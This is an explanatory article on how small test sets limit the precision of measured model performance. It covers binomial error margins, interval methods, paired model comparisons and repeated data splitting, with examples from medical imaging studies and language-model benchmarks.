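# How Test-Set Size Limits Measured Model Performance, and What Cross-Validation and Repeated Splitting Can Repair

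## What does a score on held-out data estimate?

People usually find out how well a predictive model works by testing it on examples that were not used to train it. Each example has a known answer, called a label, such as a radiologist's marking of a scan as tumour or no tumour, or the star rating on a customer review. A *learning procedure* takes a set of labelled examples, the *training set*, and produces a *trained model*, a fixed rule that returns a prediction for a new input. If the prediction is a category, the model is a *classifier*. The separate examples used to score the model form the *test set*. Dividing a dataset into these two parts once is a *single split*, or hold-out, and the *test fraction* is the share of the data that goes into the test set. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this division the "one simple trick" on which the whole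 field depends.

Data is held out because a model can memorise its training examples. *Cross-validation*, a chapter in the manual of the Python library scikit-learn, points out that a model which merely repeated the labels it had already seen would get a perfect score on its training set but predict nothing useful on new data. Most models do not memorise so completely, but a flexible model learns accidents of its training examples along with the patterns that hold elsewhere. This is called overfitting, and it makes the model's score on the training set too high.

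Raschka (2018), in *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning*, shows the effect with images of handwritten digits. He trained a simple classifier on different-sized subsets of a 3,500-image training set and scored each version on the same 1,500 separate images. As the training set grew, accuracy on the training images fell and accuracy on the separate images rose. A plot of performance on new examples against the number of training examples is called a *learning curve*. Learning curves usually climb steeply at first and then flatten.

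Scoring also needs a *loss*, a rule for how bad a wrong prediction is. For a classifier, the simplest choice is the 0-1 loss, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. For a model that predicts a number, a common choice is the squared difference between prediction and truth. The average 0-1 loss over a set of examples is the error rate, and *accuracy* is one minus the error rate, the share of right answers. Accuracy is easy to understand, but Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models*, warn that it can hide failure when one class dominates. If 190 of 200 patients are healthy, a classifier that always answers "healthy" is 95% accurate and finds nobody who is ill.

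A score on held-out data estimates a model's *true performance*, its average score on unlimited new examples from the same source. Nobody can measure true performance directly, because nobody has unlimited examples. The standard theory treats every example as an independent draw from one fixed distribution, so a score on images from one hospital's scanner estimates performance on that scanner's images and may not reflect performance on images from other scanners.

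Suppose a team has 200 labelled examples. It sets aside 40 at random, a test fraction of 20%, and trains a classifier on the other 160. The classifier gets 32 of the 40 right, so the team reports an accuracy of 80%.

Suppose the team repeated the entire exercise many times, each time with 200 fresh examples from the same source. The reported accuracies would differ. The *bias* of the estimate is the difference between their average and the true value. An *optimistic* estimate makes performance look better than it is, and a *pessimistic* one makes it look worse. The *variance* is the average squared distance of the accuracies from their own average, and its square root is the *standard error*, the typical chance deviation. Even an unbiased estimate can be far off in a single run. With 40 test examples, each answer moves the score by 2.5 percentage points, so a few lucky or unlucky draws are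 enough.

### One score, three quantities

Bias and variance are relative to a true value, and the team's 80% could be an estimate of any of three true values. In what follows, A is the learning procedure, A(D) is the model it produces from a training set D, and acc(f) is the true accuracy of a trained model f.

Taken most literally, the score estimates the true accuracy of this trained model, acc(A(D)), where D is the particular 160 examples the team drew. *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error* (Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) uses losses instead of accuracies and calls the corresponding quantity the risk. The title puts "the" in quotation marks because researchers often propose methods for estimating a model's error without stating which error they mean.

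The score can also be read as an estimate of the learning procedure's average performance at this training size, which is the mean of acc(A(D)) over all the training sets of 160 examples that the source could have supplied. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues call the corresponding loss the expected risk. This average is a property of the procedure and the training size, and no single model need match it. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) defines expected risk in the same way, but also averages over the procedure's internal randomness, such as a neural network's random starting weights, and counts any tuning as part of the procedure. If the team tries ten settings and keeps the best, the score estimates the average performance of that whole process, provided that the team uses only the training set to choose.

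After the test, the team has little reason to keep 40 good examples out of training, so it will probably run the procedure again on all 200 and use the resulting model. The true performance of this refitted model is acc(A(D)), where D is now the full dataset.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the procedure averages 79% accuracy over training sets of 160 examples. The team drew a slightly unlucky 160, and the model trained on them has a true accuracy of 78%. The model refitted on all 200 examples has a true accuracy of 81%. The team knows none of these numbers, only that the model trained on 160 examples got 32 of the 40 held-out examples right.

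The 80% score is an unbiased estimate of the trained model's true performance, 78%, because the model was already fixed when it was scored on fresh examples. It is also an unbiased estimate of the procedure's average, 79%, because the training set was itself a random draw, but it varies more widely around that value. Eve and colleagues explain why by splitting the variance of a single-split score into two parts: evaluation noise, which comes from having a finite number of test examples, and training instability, which is how much true performance varies from one trained model to the next. Only evaluation noise separates the score from the trained model's true performance, while both parts separate it from the procedure's average. With a million test examples, the score would be almost exactly 78%, but it would still be about a point below 79% because every example would have tested the same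 model.

Testing the refitted model poses a different problem. Raschka describes a dilemma that real applications cannot really avoid, because refitting on all the data probably gives the best model available but uses up the examples that could have tested it. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues likewise note that all the data will ultimately go into the final model, which typically leaves no dedicated test set. In practice, the score of the 160-example model serves as the estimate for the refitted model. On average, this estimate is pessimistic if the learning curve is still rising between 160 and 200 examples, and close to unbiased if it has flattened.

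The quantity that matters depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Someone about to deploy a classifier cares how well that classifier performs, since it may be worse than the average model the same procedure would produce from other training sets. A researcher comparing two learning procedures wants to know which one tends to produce better models, so the average matters more than any particular model. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) make this distinction in *Cross-validation*, and Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues agree. Eve and colleagues add that machine learning research is mostly about learning procedures, even though a published table of scores may look like a list of models.

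The two groups can also tolerate different faults. Raschka gives the example of three models with accuracies of 75%, 70% and 65%. An estimate that took ten points off each would leave their order unchanged, so it would do no harm to someone who only wanted the best of the three, but it would badly mislead someone who needed to know how often the best one errs. This defence of biased estimates holds only if the bias is the same for every candidate, which it may not be. In the experiments of Eve and colleagues on real data, the ranking of learning procedures could change with the size of the training set, so a comparison at 160 examples need not settle which procedure is better at 200.

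The difference between the trained model's performance and the procedure's average performance does not always matter. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues note that it is negligible for building error bars when the procedure approaches its best achievable performance faster than 1/√n, where n is the number of examples. Chance error in a score shrinks at roughly 1/√n, so under this condition the difference becomes small by comparison. Some models of fixed, limited complexity meet the condition. Random forests, which average the output of many decision trees, usually do not when the data have many features, and the difference can then be substantial.

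### Each example can train or test

The team has only 200 examples, and in any one split each example can be used for training or testing, but not both. Setting aside 100 for testing would reduce the effect of each answer on the score from 2.5 points to 1, but would leave only 100 for training. The team would get a steadier estimate of a model that is probably worse. Setting aside 10 would give a better model, but its score could change only in steps of ten points.

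Resampling methods such as k-fold cross-validation, in which each part of the data serves as the test set in turn, get around this by changing the roles from split to split. O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, base their analysis on the fact that every example then influences the result twice, once as a test case and once through the models it helps to train. Each split requires a new training run and produces a new model, so the average score naturally concerns the learning procedure. Bates and colleagues prove, for ordinary linear regression, that cross-validation estimates the procedure's average performance better than it estimates the performance of the model in hand. Someone who has received a finished model and cannot retrain it cannot swap the roles, and can get a steadier score only by using more test examples or getting more information from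 each one.

### How common small datasets are

Datasets of a few hundred examples are common. Eve and colleagues found that more than half of the 20% most used datasets on OpenML, a public platform where researchers share datasets, have fewer than 1,000 examples, so a 20% test set would have fewer than 200. They also list well-known datasets from several fields, many with hundreds or thousands of citations. The right-hand column below gives the number of examples in a 20% test set for each.

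| Field | Dataset | Examples | A 20% test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on doctor–patient visits | ACI-Bench | 207 | 41 |
| Medical image segmentation | Medical Segmentation Decathlon, ten tasks | 30 to 750 per task | 6 to 150 |
| Legal text | CUAD | 510 | 102 |
| Drug discovery | TDC ADMET, nine sets | 475 to 906 | 95 to 181 |
| Scientific text | SciDTB | 798 | about 160 |
| Code generation | MBPP | 974 | about 195 |
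| Medical questions | PubMedQA, the part with expert labels | 1,000 | 200 |

ACI-Bench is almost exactly the size of the team's dataset. Eve and colleagues picked these cases to illustrate the problem, so the list cannot show how common such sizes are. The OpenML count and surveys of the literature in particular fields are better evidence for that.

One of these is *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of 73 papers on imbalanced data, where one class is much rarer than the others. Half of the dataset entries with a reported size have 800 examples or fewer. The yeast4 benchmark, which appears in that literature, has only 51 examples of its rare class, so a 20% test set would contain about ten of them. Any score for how well a classifier finds the rare class would be based on those ten.

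Test sets are often small in medical imaging too. In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) reviewed 347 papers from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a leading conference in the field. Among the classification papers that used a test set, the median size was 500 images, and a quarter of the test sets had 98 or fewer. For segmentation, the task of outlining an organ or a lesion, the median was 62 images and the lower quartile 25, which puts the team's 40 well inside the normal range. A segmented image gives more information than a classified one, because every pixel counts rather than a single right-or-wrong answer. But the median difference in accuracy between methods in the classification papers was only 0.01, and on a test set of 40, a single answer changes accuracy by 0.025.

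Language models are commonly evaluated on small test sets, and retraining them is rarely possible. MMLU is a collection of multiple-choice exams on many subjects, and people often report its subjects separately. According to *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), its exams in clinical knowledge, professional medicine and high-school mathematics contain 252, 261 and 271 questions, and 79 language models have answered each of them. The same paper lists OpenbookQA with 500 questions and ThaiExam with 560. *PLawBench* (2026), a test of legal work, has 850 questions split into three tasks of 750, 60 and 40. The smallest task, drafting legal documents, has as many test examples as the team's held-out set. Its graders use a rubric of 23 items per question on average, which gives finer scores than right or wrong. The 24 language models in that evaluation were available only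 through their providers' interfaces, so scores on the 40 documents give some evidence about those particular models but none about how the same training recipe would do if it were run again.

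## How far can a small test set's score stray by chance?

Scoring a trained model on n random test examples is like tossing a biased coin n times. Each right answer counts as heads, and the chance of heads is the model's true accuracy, p. The number of right answers therefore follows the binomial distribution, which makes the typical error of a score easy to derive.

Count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so that the average answer is p. A right answer is 1 − p above this average and occurs with probability p. A wrong answer is p below it and occurs with probability 1 − p. The variance of a single answer is therefore p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Variances of independent answers add up, so the number of right answers out of n has variance np(1 − p). Accuracy is that number divided by n, and dividing a quantity by n divides its variance by n². This leaves p(1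 − p)/n, and the standard error is its square root:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

If the team's classifier has a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error of its score on 40 test examples is 6.3 percentage points. Scores from repeated test sets form roughly a bell curve around the true accuracy, and about 95% of them fall within 1.96 standard errors, or about 12 points, of it. The exact binomial distribution gives a similar spread. The classifier would get exactly 32 of 40 right on only 16% of test sets, and it would score 70% or lower, or 90% or higher, on about one in six.

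The table gives the same calculation for larger test sets, always with a true accuracy of 80%.

| Test examples | Standard error (points) | 95% margin (points) | Where 95% of scores fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6.3 | ±12.4 | 67.6% to 92.4% |
| 100 | 4.0 | ±7.8 | 72.2% to 87.8% |
| 200 | 2.8 | ±5.5 | 74.5% to 85.5% |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | ±2.5 | 77.5% to 82.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | ±0.8 | 79.2% to 80.8% |

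The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many examples. Even if the team tested on all 200 of its examples, leaving none for training, the margin would still be 5.5 points. The model's accuracy affects the margin less. The margin is widest at 50% accuracy, but on 40 examples it is still nearly 7 points for a model that is right 95% of the time.

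These margins cover evaluation noise only. Training instability comes on top when the score stands for the learning procedure's average accuracy.

### Ten points either way in brain imaging

Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, warned that errors of this size were common in brain imaging, where researchers were training classifiers to predict a diagnosis, or what a person was looking at, from scans. The 642 studies he pooled from several reviews and a literature search had a median of only 89 samples.

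He first returned to an experiment on real scans. He and his colleagues had split each dataset into two equal parts, run cross-validation on one part to get the score a researcher would normally report, and compared that score with the models' accuracy on the other part. The cross-validated score was at least 10 points too high in 5% of cases and at least 10 points too low in another 5%. The second part was also a finite test set, so some of the discrepancy came from chance error in the accuracy measured on it.

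To get around this problem, Varoquaux simulated data on which a simple classifier was about 75% accurate, and compared each cross-validated score with the classifier's accuracy on 10,000 fresh examples, enough to measure its true accuracy to within a point. With 100 samples, the errors were about as large as those on the brain scans, and they shrank markedly as the number of samples grew.

Varoquaux also looked at a public competition to diagnose schizophrenia from scans of 144 people. Competitors trained on scans of 86 people, and the organisers scored every entry twice, on a public test set of 30 people and a private one of 28. The two scores of the same entry often differed by as much as 15 points. Varoquaux halved this figure to estimate the error of a single score. If the errors of the two scores are independent, it is better to divide by √2, which gives about 11 points.

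Most of this scatter is the same chance variation seen in coin tosses. For a classifier with a true accuracy of 75%, testing on 100 independent cases gives a range of 7 points either way. Varoquaux's ranges run from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so they leave out 10% of cases and are narrower than the 95% margins in the table. The rest of the scatter comes from variation in training and from scans that are not independent, such as several from one person. His rule of thumb for the error in cross-validated accuracy is 15 points either way with 30 samples, 10 with 100, 6 with 300 and 3 with 1,000. With errors this wide, an analyst can also get an impressive score by trying many methods, as he showed on data with scrambled labels.

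### How many test examples are enough

Solving the margin for n gives the size of test set that a chosen precision needs:

n = z² p(1 − p)/ε²

Here ε is the margin and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. In *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems*, Rudd, Andrews and Tully (2025) calculate that an expected score of 80% with a margin of 5 points takes about 246 examples, which is more than the team has in total. A margin of 10 points would take 62 examples, 2 points about 1,540, and 1 point about 6,150. The formula needs a guess at p before testing. A cautious planner can use 50%, the worst case, which raises the requirement for a 5-point margin to 385.

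The n in this formula is the number of examples that the measure uses, which for many measures is far smaller than the test set. Recall is the share of positive cases that a classifier finds, so only the positive cases count toward n. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) gives the example of 2,000 texts, of which 300 contain the theme that a classifier is meant to detect. If it finds 88% of those 300, the margin on its recall is 3.7 points. Using 2,000 as n would wrongly give 1.4 points. With only 30 positive texts, the margin grows to almost 12 points.

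If one in ten of the team's examples were positive, a random test set of 40 would contain about four positives. With four, measured recall could change only in steps of 25 points, so it would be close to worthless as an estimate, even though accuracy would still have the usual 12-point margin.

The rarer class also limits how precisely a test set can measure the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. With 10 positives and 190 negatives there are 1,900 pairs to compare, but each positive appears in 190 of them, so one unusually hard positive can make up to 190 comparisons go wrong together. More negatives would locate each positive's rank more exactly, but the AUC would still depend on the same ten positives. With unlimited negatives, the AUC is the average, over the positives, of the share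 of negatives that score lower, and its standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of positives.

Medical statisticians therefore plan by counting events, meaning patients who have the outcome that the model predicts. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, repeatedly drew samples of different sizes from a large patient dataset and tested six published models on them. They recommend at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more. Even with 100 events, a recall of 80% has a margin of nearly 8 points, by the table above. *External validation of clinical prediction models* cites a stricter preference for more than 250 each of events and non-events.

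Such rules require large samples when outcomes are rare. *External Validation Study of First Trimester Obstetric Prediction Models (Expect Study I)*, a study of pregnancy complications, assumed that each outcome would affect at least 4% of pregnancies. It therefore needed about 2,500 women to see 100 events, and aimed to recruit 2,750 to allow for dropouts.

No single number of events suits every purpose. In *Sample size calculation to externally validate scoring systems*, the number required to assess calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies, rose from 42 to 430 as the tolerated calibration error fell from 2 to 0.25 on the index used there. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* shows that calibration is also unstable in small test sets. Its example model predicts deterioration in covid-19 patients, and its predictions are correct by construction,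 yet its calibration curves differ across 100 random samples of 100 people with about 43 events each.

### Intervals when examples are few or scores extreme

So far we have treated the true accuracy p as known. In practice, the team knows only its score and wants a *confidence interval*, a range built to contain p with a stated frequency. A method's *coverage* is how often its intervals actually contain p. The textbook method, called the normal or Wald interval, substitutes the observed score for p in the standard error and extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. For 32 correct answers out of 40, the interval runs from 67.6% to 92.4%.

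This substitution works poorly when n is small or the score is near 0 or 1. A model that gets all 40 examples right has an estimated standard error of zero, so its interval has no width. A model that gets 38 right has an interval that ends at 101.8%. Above 50%, a score that is too high by chance also gives too small a standard error, so the interval is both centered too high and too narrow.

Edwin Wilson's interval, from 1927, contains every value of p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), computed from that p instead of from the observed score. Its ends are the two roots of a quadratic equation. The interval's centre is shifted from the observed score towards 50%, as if the test set contained about four extra examples, half of them right and half wrong. Alan Agresti and Brent Coull later proposed a simpler version that adds two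 right and two wrong answers and then applies the normal formula.

The Clopper-Pearson interval, from 1934, uses exact binomial probabilities. Its lower end is the true accuracy at which 32 or more right answers would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the true accuracy at which 32 or fewer would. This guarantees coverage of at least 95%, but the intervals are usually wider than necessary.

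A Bayesian analysis starts from a *prior*, a distribution describing beliefs about the model's accuracy before the test. If the prior treats all accuracies from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the distribution after the test is a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + (number right) and 1 + (number wrong). The middle 95% of this distribution is a *credible interval*, which has a 95% probability of containing the true accuracy, given the prior.

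| Score on 40 examples | Normal | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Bayesian, flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 right (80%) | 67.6% to 92.4% | 65.2% to 89.5% | 64.4% to 90.9% | 65.1% to 89.4% |
| 38 right (95%) | 88.2% to 101.8% | 83.5% to 98.6% | 83.1% to 99.4% | 83.5% to 98.5% |
| 40 right (100%) | 100% to 100% | 91.2% to 100% | 91.2% to 100% | 91.4% to 99.9% |

Exact calculation shows that, for a true accuracy of 80% and 40 test examples, the normal interval contains the true accuracy on 90.5% of test sets. It lies wholly above the true accuracy on 7.6% of test sets and wholly below it on 1.9%, so when it misses, it usually overstates the model's accuracy. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals each contain the true accuracy 92.8% of the time, and the Clopper-Pearson interval does so 97.3% of the time. Because a score on 40 examples can take only 41 values, coverage jumps up and down as the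 true accuracy changes, so a fair comparison of the intervals has to average over many accuracies.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared interval methods on simulated test sets. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 test sets for each accuracy at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 examples). They then counted how often each method's intervals contained the true accuracy. The normal interval, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples, fell short of its stated coverage at every size. Even at 100 examples, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their stated coverage even with very few examples, while Clopper-Pearson intervals were too wide.

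This simulation favours the Bayesian method because the true accuracies came from the same flat distribution that the method uses as its prior. When Bowyer and colleagues repeated the experiment with accuracies concentrated in a narrower range, the Bayesian intervals were too wide, though the problem faded fairly quickly with more data. They also decline to name a sample size above which the normal interval is safe, since that depends on the case.

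The bootstrap is a popular way to get an interval without a formula. In its simplest form, the percentile bootstrap, an analyst draws a new set of the same size from the test results, with replacement, and recomputes the score. The analyst repeats this thousands of times and reports the middle 95% of the recomputed scores. This method shares the normal interval's main weakness. If all 40 answers are right, every redrawn set is also perfect, so the interval has no width. Bowyer and colleagues found its coverage too low in small samples. Anglin found the same in simulations with 10 to 250 examples and true values between 50% and 95%, where the normal interval and the percentile bootstrap were the least accurate methods.

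André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, report better results for the bootstrap. They used results from 19 real models for each of 12 classification and 12 segmentation tasks. For each model and task, they fitted a smooth distribution to the results, treated it as the truth, drew 10,000 artificial test sets from it at most test-set sizes, and checked how often the intervals covered the true value. For accuracy with only 10 cases, the Wilson interval covered it about 95% of the time and the percentile bootstrap 91%. From about 25 cases upwards, the difference was too small to matter. Over all the measures they tried, the percentile bootstrap was the most dependable.

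The disagreement comes mostly from what each group tested. Wilson's formula applies only to proportions such as accuracy and recall, while André and colleagues also needed intervals for AUC, medians and many other measures. For accuracy, the Wilson interval is at least as good as the bootstrap and takes one line of code. The F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of the model's positive calls that are correct), is not a simple proportion, and there is no settled method for it. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval computed from the counts of true and false positives and negatives, while Anglin adds a few invented cases to each of those four counts before running the bootstrap.

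Changing the formula does not fix a test set whose examples are not independent. Suppose the team's 40 test images came in pairs from 20 patients, and the model always got both images in a pair right or both wrong. The test set would then hold only 20 independent answers, and the margin would be 17.5 points instead of 12.4. Real cases lie between this and full independence. A standard correction widens the standard error according to how strongly answers within a group agree, but in Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, the resulting intervals still missed the true score too often on small test sets. Anglin found that analysts must correct both the effective number of examples and the distribution that supplies the 1.96.

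### Two models on the same test set

Researchers often care more about whether a new model beats an old one than about one model's accuracy. Suppose that on the same 500 test items, the old model gets 400 right (80%) and the new one 410 (82%). If the models had been tested on separate sets of 500 items, the variances of their scores would add, and the standard error of the gap would be √(0.80 × 0.20/500 + 0.82 × 0.18/500), or 2.5 points. The 95% margin would be 4.9 points, more than twice the gap.

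But the models faced the same items, and a hard item tends to defeat both. For each item, let the difference be +1 if only the new model is right, −1 if only the old one is right, and 0 if both are right or both wrong. The average difference, d, is the gap in accuracy. The average squared difference is the share of items on which exactly one model is right, which can stand as q. The variance of a single difference is therefore q − d², and the standard error of the gap is

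SE = √((q − d²)/n)

If the two models disagree on 10% of the 500 items, then exactly one of them is right on each of those 50 items. A gap of 10 right answers means that the new model was right on 30 of them and the old one on 20. The paired standard error is √((0.10 − 0.0004)/500), or 1.4 points, and the margin is 2.8. Pairing nearly halves the margin, but it still exceeds the 2-point gap.

McNemar's test, a standard method from 1947, uses only the 50 items on which the models disagree, because the 450 on which they agree have no bearing on which is better. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a fair coin toss. Fifty fair tosses split 30 to 20 or more unevenly about 20% of the time.

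The benefit of pairing depends on how much the models' errors overlap. Two models with these accuracies and unrelated errors would disagree on 31% of the items, and the paired formula would give the same 4.9-point margin as the unpaired one. When models agree on most items, a small test set can distinguish them more easily than their individual error bars suggest.

About 960 items would bring the paired margin down to 2 points, but that would not be enough to detect a true gap of 2 points reliably, because chance would put the observed gap below the margin about half the time. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, uses the standard formula for an 80% chance of detection, which replaces 1.96 with 1.96 + 0.84:

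N = (1.96 + 0.84)² (q − d²)/d²

In the example, the paired formula requires about 1,950 items, while the unpaired formula requires about 6,000. Across 40 pairs of language models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that the unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many items as the paired one.

He also warns that ordinary sample-size calculators can give too small a number for paired comparisons. The usual adjustment for pairing multiplies the unpaired requirement by one minus the correlation between the two models' answers. Several common calculators return a figure that counts the variance of only one model, so the adjustment gives half the right answer. For accuracies of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, three of the five tools he examined led to 515 items when the comparison needed 1,028.

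Rearranging the same formula gives the smallest gap that a test set can reliably detect, roughly 2.8 × √(q/n). According to *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), this limit varies between pairs of models, even on the same test set, because it depends on how often the two models disagree. If they disagree on 10% of items, the limit is 4 points for 500 items, about 6 points for 200, and 14 points for the team's 40. A finding of "no significant difference" on a few hundred items is therefore weak evidence that two models are equally good.

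These paired formulas all rely on the normal approximation, which becomes unreliable when the models disagree on only a few items. In simulations of paired tests, Bowyer and colleagues found that every non-Bayesian interval they tried had far too little coverage when n was small, and they recommend a Bayesian model that accounts for the pairing.

### What this means for published comparisons

In medical imaging, many published comparisons rest on gaps of this kind. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence intervals uncovered*, reviewed all 221 segmentation papers from the 2023 MICCAI conference and found only one that gave a confidence interval for its model's performance. They therefore reconstructed intervals for the usual segmentation score, the Dice coefficient, which measures the overlap between the model's outline and the reference outline on a scale from 0 to 1.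 To do this, they estimated how much the score varied between images from its average, a method that worked fairly well when they checked it on 56 earlier competitions. For the 77 papers with enough information, the median interval was 0.03 wide, while the median gap between the best method and the runner-up was 0.01. In 65% of these papers, the runner-up's average lay inside the winner's interval.

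Checking whether the runner-up's score falls inside the winner's interval is a crude test of whether the winner is better, because both methods ran on the same images and the interval ignores the pairing. A runner-up can fall inside the interval and still be reliably worse. Christodoulou and colleagues accounted for the pairing in their 2025 review of 347 papers. For each paper, they estimated the probability of a false claim, meaning the probability, given the reported results, that the runner-up was actually at least as good as the winner. This probability can't exceed 50%, because the winner scored higher.

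For classification, the paired comparison uses the number of images that only the winner got right and the number that only the runner-up got right. Papers rarely report these counts, but readers can calculate them from the two accuracies and the share of images that both methods got right. The reviewers used 67% for that share, a typical value from experiments on 12 other medical imaging tasks. Suppose a paper reports accuracies of 80% and 79% on 500 images. If both methods were right on the same 67% of images, the winner alone was right on 65 images and the runner-up alone on 60. Under a flat prior, the probability that the runner-up is at least as good is about 33%.

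That example uses the median test-set size and the median gap for classification papers. The probability of a false claim was above 5% in 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the segmentation papers, and above 30% in 58% and 25%, respectively. Yet more than 80% of the papers claimed to beat earlier methods, and only 13% of classification papers and 10% of segmentation papers ran any significance test.

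These percentages come from the 43 classification and 131 segmentation papers that reported enough to calculate with, so the classification figure in particular describes a small subset. They also depend on an assumed overlap between methods, although the conclusions held when the reviewers replaced the typical overlap with its lower or upper quartile. A claim may still be true when the probability is above 5%, but the published numbers do not establish it. The estimates may also be too lenient, because the reviewers took each reported score at face value, and a score would be inflated if a researcher tried several versions on the test set and published the best one.

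Segmentation papers did better despite their much smaller test sets, since each segmented image yields more information. André and colleagues found that segmentation typically needed about 50 cases for an interval 0.1 wide (5 points either way), while classification needed about 250, close to the 246 that the coin-tossing formula gives. The standard error of an average is the spread of individual scores divided by √n, so scores that vary less need fewer cases. Right-or-wrong answers at 80% accuracy have a spread of 0.4, while a width of 0.1 on 50 images implies a spread of about 0.18 for Dice scores.

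Other measures need more test cases. For a confidence interval with a total width of 0.05, the mean Dice score needed about 250 cases and balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class, needed about 1,000. AUC had not reached that precision even at 1,000. Intervals failed badly mostly on tasks with unbalanced classes. With 50 test cases and the percentile bootstrap, every serious coverage failure for accuracy occurred on an unbalanced dataset, as did 18 of the 23 for balanced accuracy.

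Christodoulou and colleagues estimate that a classification paper needs a test set of at least 4,000 images, 8 times the median size, to support a gain of 0.01 in accuracy. A segmentation paper needs about 620 images, roughly 10 times the median for such papers, to support a gain of 0.01 in the Dice score. Groups with only a few hundred labelled cases cannot reach either size.

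## What is lost by setting examples aside for testing?

The cost of keeping test examples out of training depends on the learning curve, which the team does not know. Suppose that the procedure's average accuracy after training on m examples is

accuracy = 0.85 − 0.5/√m

This curve is invented and levels off towards 85%. Training on all 200 examples gives 81.5% accuracy, which is what the team can expect from the model it refits after testing. The table compares three ways of splitting the data. The bias is the expected accuracy at each training size minus 81.5%, and the standard error comes from the binomial formula. The last column is the square root of the sum of their squares.

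| Training / test | Expected accuracy | Bias (points) | Standard error (points) | Combined error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 100 | 80.0% | −1.5 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| 160 / 40 | 81.0% | −0.4 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| 180 / 20 | 81.3% | −0.2 | 8.7 | 8.7 |

All three scores underestimate the refitted model's accuracy on average, but chance error is much larger than this bias. It is nearly 3 times as large for the 50/50 split, 15 times for 80/20 and 45 times for 90/10. The 80/20 score would therefore exceed the refitted model's accuracy about half the time. A larger dataset would not change these ratios much, because both kinds of error shrink at about 1/√n on this curve. With 2,000 examples and an 80/20 split, chance error would still be about 14 times the bias.

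The combined error is smallest, at 4.2 points, when the team tests on about 112 examples and trains on 88. This split is best only for judging the refitted model. If the team deployed the model trained on 88 examples, it would lose 1.8 points of accuracy.

Real learning curves can be steeper. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, simulated single splits with data from a trial of 20,207 trauma patients, 3,089 of whom died within 28 days. Their model predicted death from four clinical measurements and ten noise variables. They drew 500 samples at each of several sizes and split each sample 70:30. A sample of 200 gave 140 patients for training, with about 21 deaths, and 60 for testing, with about nine. For samples of 200, the AUC on the test patients was on average clearly below the 0.815 achieved by a model built on the whole dataset,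 and it varied widely from sample to sample. A 90:10 split made it vary even more. Much of the shortfall occurred because the model was actually worse, since it had 14 predictors and only about 21 deaths to learn from, while the model built on the whole dataset had thousands.

### The same patients, split a thousand ways

Eve and colleagues list several reasons why benchmark scores vary, including a neural network's random starting weights and the tuning of its settings. They name data splitting as the most important. Researchers can see its effect by reshuffling one dataset, splitting it again and repeating the training and testing.

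An, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Radiomics machine learning study with a small sample size*, split their data into training and test sets 1,000 times. Radiomics means turning medical images into large numbers of measured features and training a model on them. The study used brain MRI scans for two tasks. The easier was to tell glioblastoma, a primary brain tumour, from a single metastasis that had spread from elsewhere, in 167 patients. The harder was to tell low-grade from high-grade meningioma in 258 patients. The researchers also ran each task on a random half of its patients. For each 70:30 split, they kept the class proportions the same in both sets, chose the settings by cross-validation within the training set, and trained a form of regression that discards weak predictors.

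| Task | Patients | Test patients (approx.) | Mean test AUC | Standard deviation across splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glioblastoma or metastasis | 167 | 50 | 0.928 | 0.038 |
| Same, half the patients | 84 | 25 | 0.879 | 0.072 |
| Meningioma grade | 258 | 77 | 0.799 | 0.045 |
| Same, half the patients | 129 | 39 | 0.697 | 0.073 |

Individual splits could be badly misleading. In one split of the full meningioma dataset, the model had an AUC of 0.882 in cross-validation on the training set and 0.667 on the test set. In another, the figures were 0.709 and 0.911. A researcher who had drawn only one of these splits would have reported either that a promising model had failed or that the model was strong.

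The two figures moved in opposite directions because the pool of patients was fixed. If most of the easy cases fall in the training set, more of the hard ones are left for the test set. *Classification performance bias between training and test sets* found the same pattern in a small mammography dataset, where splits with a higher training AUC had a lower test AUC. With image features alone, the test AUC ranged from 0.59 to 0.73.

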